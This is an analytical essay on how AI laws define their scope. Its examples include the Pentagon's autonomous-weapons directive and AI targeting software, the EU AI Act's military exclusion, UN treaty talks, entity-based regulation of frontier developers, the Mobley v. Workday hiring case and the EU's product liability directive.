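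The public record therefore does not establish whether Maven or Claude caused the deaths. One can still ask which kinds of fault the directive would have required someone to look for.

| Possible fault in a strike of this kind | Would the directive require a check? |
|---|---|
| An outdated record describes a civilian building as military | Probably not, if the record is in separate targeting software |
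| A model ranks the building too highly | Probably not, for the same reason |
| An officer approves the target without checking it | Only in part: operators of the weapon need training, but no rule covers how officers use the targeting software |
| The bomb misses the coordinates | Yes, through weapon testing |

A bomb can pass every test and land exactly where it was aimed, yet still hit a school because someone supplied the wrong coordinates. The law of war still applies to the people who ordered the strike, but the duties it imposes do not amount to testing the targeting software before use.

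Democratic lawmakers have written to defence officials because they fear that the Pentagon put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's use of AI.

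The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by early December. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon must brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The briefing need not be public, so the directive could have changed without outsiders knowing. As far as is publicly known, the 2023 edition is still in force.

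The Pentagon has gone ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

The White House did not tell the Pentagon how to define an autonomous weapon, but its memorandum uses the 2020 federal statute's definition of AI, which may exclude hand-written rules. If the Pentagon limited the new edition of its directive to AI in that sense, the directive might no longer cover a radar-hunting drone that follows a fixed rule. The Pentagon could avoid this by continuing to define autonomous weapons by what they do.

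The White House also wants contracts to bar companies from disabling or materially changing, without government approval, any AI system the military depends on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* connects this clause with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow Claude's use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If a supplier forbids the use of its model in "autonomous weapons", and both sides use the directive's definition of the term, the military can still use the model to nominate targets for an officer to approve.

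### How far to extend the definition

Horowitz defended the existing design when the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, describing the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". There is a good case for that design. Because the definition depends on whether a weapon selects and attacks targets, it applied to drones that nobody had built in 2012. It also focuses senior officials' attention on weapons that attack without a person choosing the target, and leaves responsibility for other strikes with the officers who order them.

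Tan largely agrees with the definitions but wants the Pentagon to explain how they apply to target groups and to newer AI, such as agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". These clarifications would help with the case of the scattered tanks, but they would help less with targeting software unless the Pentagon also stated when such software is part of a weapon system.

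Bondar and Mande argue that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. They would broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover "any agent" that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, including one "running as the software" that commands a munition. Under this definition, a program that chose ten targets and sent ten drones to attack them would itself need approval, even if each drone only flew to the coordinates it received.

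The proposal would close one gap but not the one illustrated by Maven, because its definition still depends on the absence of human intervention. A program whose nominations an officer approves would remain outside it. CSIS also describes the proposal as covering any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which is far broader than the proposed definition. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two versions before it could know which software to review.

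The same paper shows that the terms lack fixed meanings. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, yet they call Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous". Tan writes that the V2U can reportedly find, select and attack a target alone.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 comes closest to covering Maven. It would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the guidelines would cover software for planning operations, developing targets and recommending attacks.

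The phrase "materially influence" resembles Colorado's test for automated decisions and could lead to similar disputes. For example, a program that predicts cloud cover over a target might influence when a force attacks. The rule also lists "support" and "recommend" as alternatives, so it would still cover software that an officer can overrule. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told the magazine that oversight is needed but warned that excessive controls could make the military miss opportunities.

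| Rule or proposal | Program ranks targets and an officer selects | Program selects targets and sends drones to attack them |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Probably not covered | Arguably covered, if the program and drones form one weapon system |
| Bondar and Mande's definition | Not covered | Covered |
| House proposal | Covered by guidelines | Covered by guidelines |

The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The draft would also ban using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A provision from Senator Mark Kelly is meant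 to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

Two less prominent parts of the Senate draft might be more useful to an investigation like the one into Minab. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. With such records, investigators could see whether a target came from an old database entry, a model's ranking or an officer's choice. This would work only if the law applied to the targeting software as well as the weapon. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check these systems, also faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

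Neither version appears to have become law by early December. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to add safeguards to the bill.

### The EU's military exclusion

The EU AI Act would not fill these gaps for European armed forces, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of the type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army.

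The word "exclusively" limits the EU AI Act's military exemption. Suppose a company sells image-recognition software to an army for finding tanks and to a police force for identifying suspects. The Act applies only to the police use. Under Recital 24, a military system also comes under the Act if someone later uses it, even temporarily, for a civilian or law-enforcement purpose.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. A developer that sells a language model to the European public would therefore keep its duties as a model provider even if an army also used the model for targeting. Those duties would not require the developer to test the army's targeting system, and the army would have no duties under the Act for that use.

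### The UN talks on a definition

Human Rights Watch considers national policies such as the Pentagon's inadequate and wants a treaty. The treaty would ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people, and it would regulate other autonomous weapons. Unlike a Pentagon directive, a treaty could bind several countries, but governments would first have to agree on which weapons to ban.

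Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. According to Just Security, the process began with a mandate in 2013, and a group of government experts was still negotiating a draft text in 2025. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* had set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. By July 2026 governments had not agreed on one, partly because they disagreed about the definition of autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

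The group's 2025 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Under that wording, a program that sends targets straight to a drone could count as a component of the weapon system. A program that suggests targets for an officer to approve would probably fall outside the definition, even if the officer approves every one.

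## Rules that do not depend on where the AI begins and ends

Lawmakers can protect people from AI without agreeing on how to define it. They can name the risk they want to reduce, supervise the companies that build the most powerful models, apply older laws that hold regardless of the technology, or make manufacturers pay for injuries their products cause. These approaches avoid many of the disputes about models, systems and human involvement, but each raises a smaller version of the definition problem.

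### Naming the risk

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argues that laws should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to define their scope. He checked definitions from computer scientists, legal scholars and governments against six requirements. A legal definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough for new technology. In his view, existing definitions clearly met only the last requirement. They can cover too much, for example, because a program that plays games and one that advises a judge can both count as AI, although only the second needs regulating.

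Schuett proposes that legislators identify what causes a risk and write that into the law. The cause may be how developers make a system (such as by reinforcement learning), what people use it for (such as facial recognition) or what it can do (such as moving physical objects). He prefers to combine these, and his sample clause covers "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". A court could apply that clause without deciding whether the software is intelligent or infers anything.

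A definition based on what a system can do may last for many years, as the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon has, but a list of techniques becomes outdated much faster. Schuett considers it unknown whether developers will still use today's techniques in the future, and expects new uses to appear. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a similar problem with rules based on the scale of training. While progress came from ever larger training runs, regulators could follow it by tracking scarce chips and energy, but tracking them becomes less useful as developers find other ways to improve their models.

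The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had one annex listing the techniques that counted as AI and another listing the high-risk uses. Schuett thought that these two annexes determined what the draft covered and that the term AI was an "empty shell". Legislators later dropped the list of techniques but kept the list of uses. They no longer had to update the first list, but coverage now depends heavily on the word "infers", so the status of a logistic regression is still uncertain.

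Combining elements with "and" also gives companies more ways to avoid the law, because a system that fails any one condition is not covered. If a police supplier trains its face-matching model without labelled examples, the model no longer uses supervised learning and the sample clause does not apply, although officers can still arrest the wrong person. A law that named only the use would be harder to avoid.

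One capability Schuett suggests is making decisions without human involvement. A rule limited to systems with that capability would exclude software that only makes recommendations. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues is a good reason not to limit a rule this way, because people in it largely followed biased recommendations.

### Supervising the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to companies. As an illustration, the rules would cover a developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of advanced, general AI models. The paper compares this with bank supervision. Regulators supervise the bank because a failure in one department can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas they can approve a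 drug itself because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

A law about models has to specify when a modified model counts as a new one. Under this proposal, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models".

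Supervising the company works best for risks that no single model creates. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly skilled agent without access to dangerous biological data, and the other is much weaker but has some of that data. Each model might look acceptable when tested alone, but the two could be dangerous together. Supervising the company would also have suited OpenAI's July 2026 break-in, because nobody would have had to decide whether 1,200 agents were one system or many.

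A spending test could also cover companies that compute thresholds miss, such as a rich developer whose largest model is just below California's limit.

A developer might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American companies at the frontier. This is convincing, but the definition of the spending is weaker. A company that spends $1.3 billion on AI, including $400 million on models that rank advertisements and steer warehouse robots, would be below the limit because only $900 million goes on general models. The company would have to decide in its accounts which models count as general-purpose, and its accountants would also have some choice about how to divide the cost of shared computers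 and staff.

The proposal also leaves out smaller developers and the firms that use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no "very good answer" for less advanced developers if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models. They do not consider narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. The vendor of a job-application screener, the employer that buys it and the bank with a boosted-tree model would therefore have no duties under the proposal. That is reasonable for a proposal about the most advanced AI, but supervising developers therefore cannot replace laws about decisions.

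The US executive branch has been considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would also apply to companies. In the version Lawfare describes, the rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling.

### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

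US discrimination law, which is decades older than today's hiring software, forbids employers from rejecting people because of their race, age or disability. It can also forbid a practice that disadvantages such a group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended that effect. Both rules apply whether the employer uses a neural network, a spreadsheet or paper records. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether they also apply to the company that supplies the hiring software.

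Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and that employers rejected every application. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor and that the law did not cover it.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). The federal discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. A company can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. Lin found nothing in these laws that treats a delegated task differently because software performs it.

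She illustrated the gap this fills with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers use it without knowing. The employers do not intend to discriminate, so unless the vendor is liable, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin did not extend this reasoning to every supplier. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out every applicant over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections. She also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency and the claim of intentional discrimination, though Mobley can ask to revive the latter if he finds evidence of intent.

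The case has since moved slowly:

- In May 2025, in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the court let applicants aged forty and over receive notice of the age claim and join it. The test at this stage was only "loosely akin to a plausibility standard".
- In March 2026 the court allowed applicants, as well as existing employees, to bring claims under federal age law about practices with unequal effects. HR Dive (2026) reports that the plaintiffs then amended their California and disability claims.
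- In June the court let the California claims continue but ruled that attorney–client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data. In July it refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider class actions on race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

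The court has not decided whether Workday acted as an agent or whether its tools disadvantaged anyone. In 2024 it had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

Workday now argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. It also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is relevant, but it is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Age bias would show up as a difference between the success rates of older and younger applicants, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age.

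### The job-application screener in court

In the earlier example of 200 applicants, 15 of 100 people from group A and 5 of 100 from group B got interviews after the cut-off and the human review. Suppose the groups differ by race. The gap is about 2.4 times the typical variation from chance, and US courts often treat a gap of more than about two times as significant.

The rejected applicants could challenge the use of the score with that cut-off as one hiring practice, based on the joint effect that the three AI duties in the example did not cover. The employer would then have to show that the practice was related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer cannot avoid liability because the vendor built the model, and the vendor may also be liable if its tool took over the screening. This closes the combination gap, but only after the applicants have been rejected.

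The line between AI and ordinary software still matters for the vendor, though not for the employer, because Lin relied on the allegation that Workday's software does more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". A vendor whose product follows hand-written rules, only adding up points that the employer chose, looks more like the spreadsheet maker.

The size of the group matters too. If only ten people from each group had applied, and the cut-off had let through three from one and one from the other, the gap would be about 1.1 times the typical variation, which is too small to rule out chance. Applicants to small employers need to combine their results to show a pattern, so the March hearing could decide whether most of them have a practical claim. Workday says combining the results would be wrong because each customer configures the features for itself.

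The ruling on bias tests may also allow a vendor that tests its tool through its lawyers to withhold the results from the people its tool rejected. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to publish a summary of their audits. Applicants also get less help from the federal government than before. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to claims about unequal effects. The federal employment-discrimination agency had supported Mobley's case but had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

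Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### Product liability through the parts

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Recital 13, reproduced by Lexaris, confirms that software is a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The directive has no inference test and no compute threshold. Four of its terms do most of the work:

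- A product has a **defect** if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether it keeps learning after sale and how it will foreseeably interact with other products.
- A **component** is anything, physical or digital, that someone integrates into a product or connects with it.
- A **related service** is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation device. It counts as a component.
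- **Damage** means death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of property or data, with exceptions for professional use.

In one version of the earlier example, a factory press uses a camera and a trained model to detect a hand, and then stops. The press maker bought the model from another company and wrote the stopping rule itself. An online service adjusts the camera to the lighting. A worker loses two fingers. The table shows who would be liable for three possible faults.

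| Fault | Press maker | Supplier of the part |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not recognise hands in gloves | Liable | Liable |
| The online service sends a wrong setting | Liable | Liable, if the service counts as a component |
| Every part meets its specification, but together they react too slowly | Liable | Probably not liable |

The third fault could be a delay in stopping the press. The camera takes ten pictures a second, and to avoid false alarms, the rule stops the press only after three pictures in a row show a hand. That takes at least 0.2 seconds, and the brake needs another 0.1, so if the tool reaches the hand after 0.25 seconds, the press always stops too late. The worker can still claim because the finished press is unsafe, even though no single part is defective. If several companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

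She would normally have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, which is difficult without the press's logs. The directive eases this burden in stages:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the press was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the press broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
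3. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The defence might help with an unforeseeable failure of a trained model, but not with a failure to recognise gloves, which anyone could have tested for.

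Both the coverage gap and the combination gap close here. As under the Machinery Regulation, it makes no difference whether the press uses a trained model. A manufacturer that still controls the software after sale can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one needed for safety.

Recital 13 still excludes information from the definition of a product, so a court may have to decide whether a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose is defective software or a source of wrong information. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply non-commercially (IAPP, 2024). If the press maker had used such a model, the worker could claim from the press maker but not from the model's developer.

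The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A press sold in November 2026 falls under older rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their own laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An injured person generally cannot sue a company on the basis of a directive alone, so in a country that misses the deadline she would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

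### Harms that liability does not reach

Rejected job applicants get little from the new directive. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not count as damage by themselves, so the applicants would have to use discrimination or data-protection law. A borrower wrongly refused a loan by a bank, or a person sent a false debt notice like those in Australia's Robodebt scheme, would have the same problem. An applicant could claim for medically recognised depression, but would struggle to prove that one screener had caused it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make some claims over harm from AI systems easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

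To bring a claim, someone must also know about the harm and be able to connect it to a defendant. Women whom a biased job advertisement never reached have no rejection letter to show a lawyer. Even rejected applicants may not learn that software scored them, which is one of the main disputes in the Workday case.

Liability can make companies more careful, but only up to the amount they can pay. A developer with $200 million in assets that causes $5 billion of damage can compensate its victims for only 4 per cent of their losses. Without insurance, it loses no more than if the damage had been $200 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent the larger disaster.
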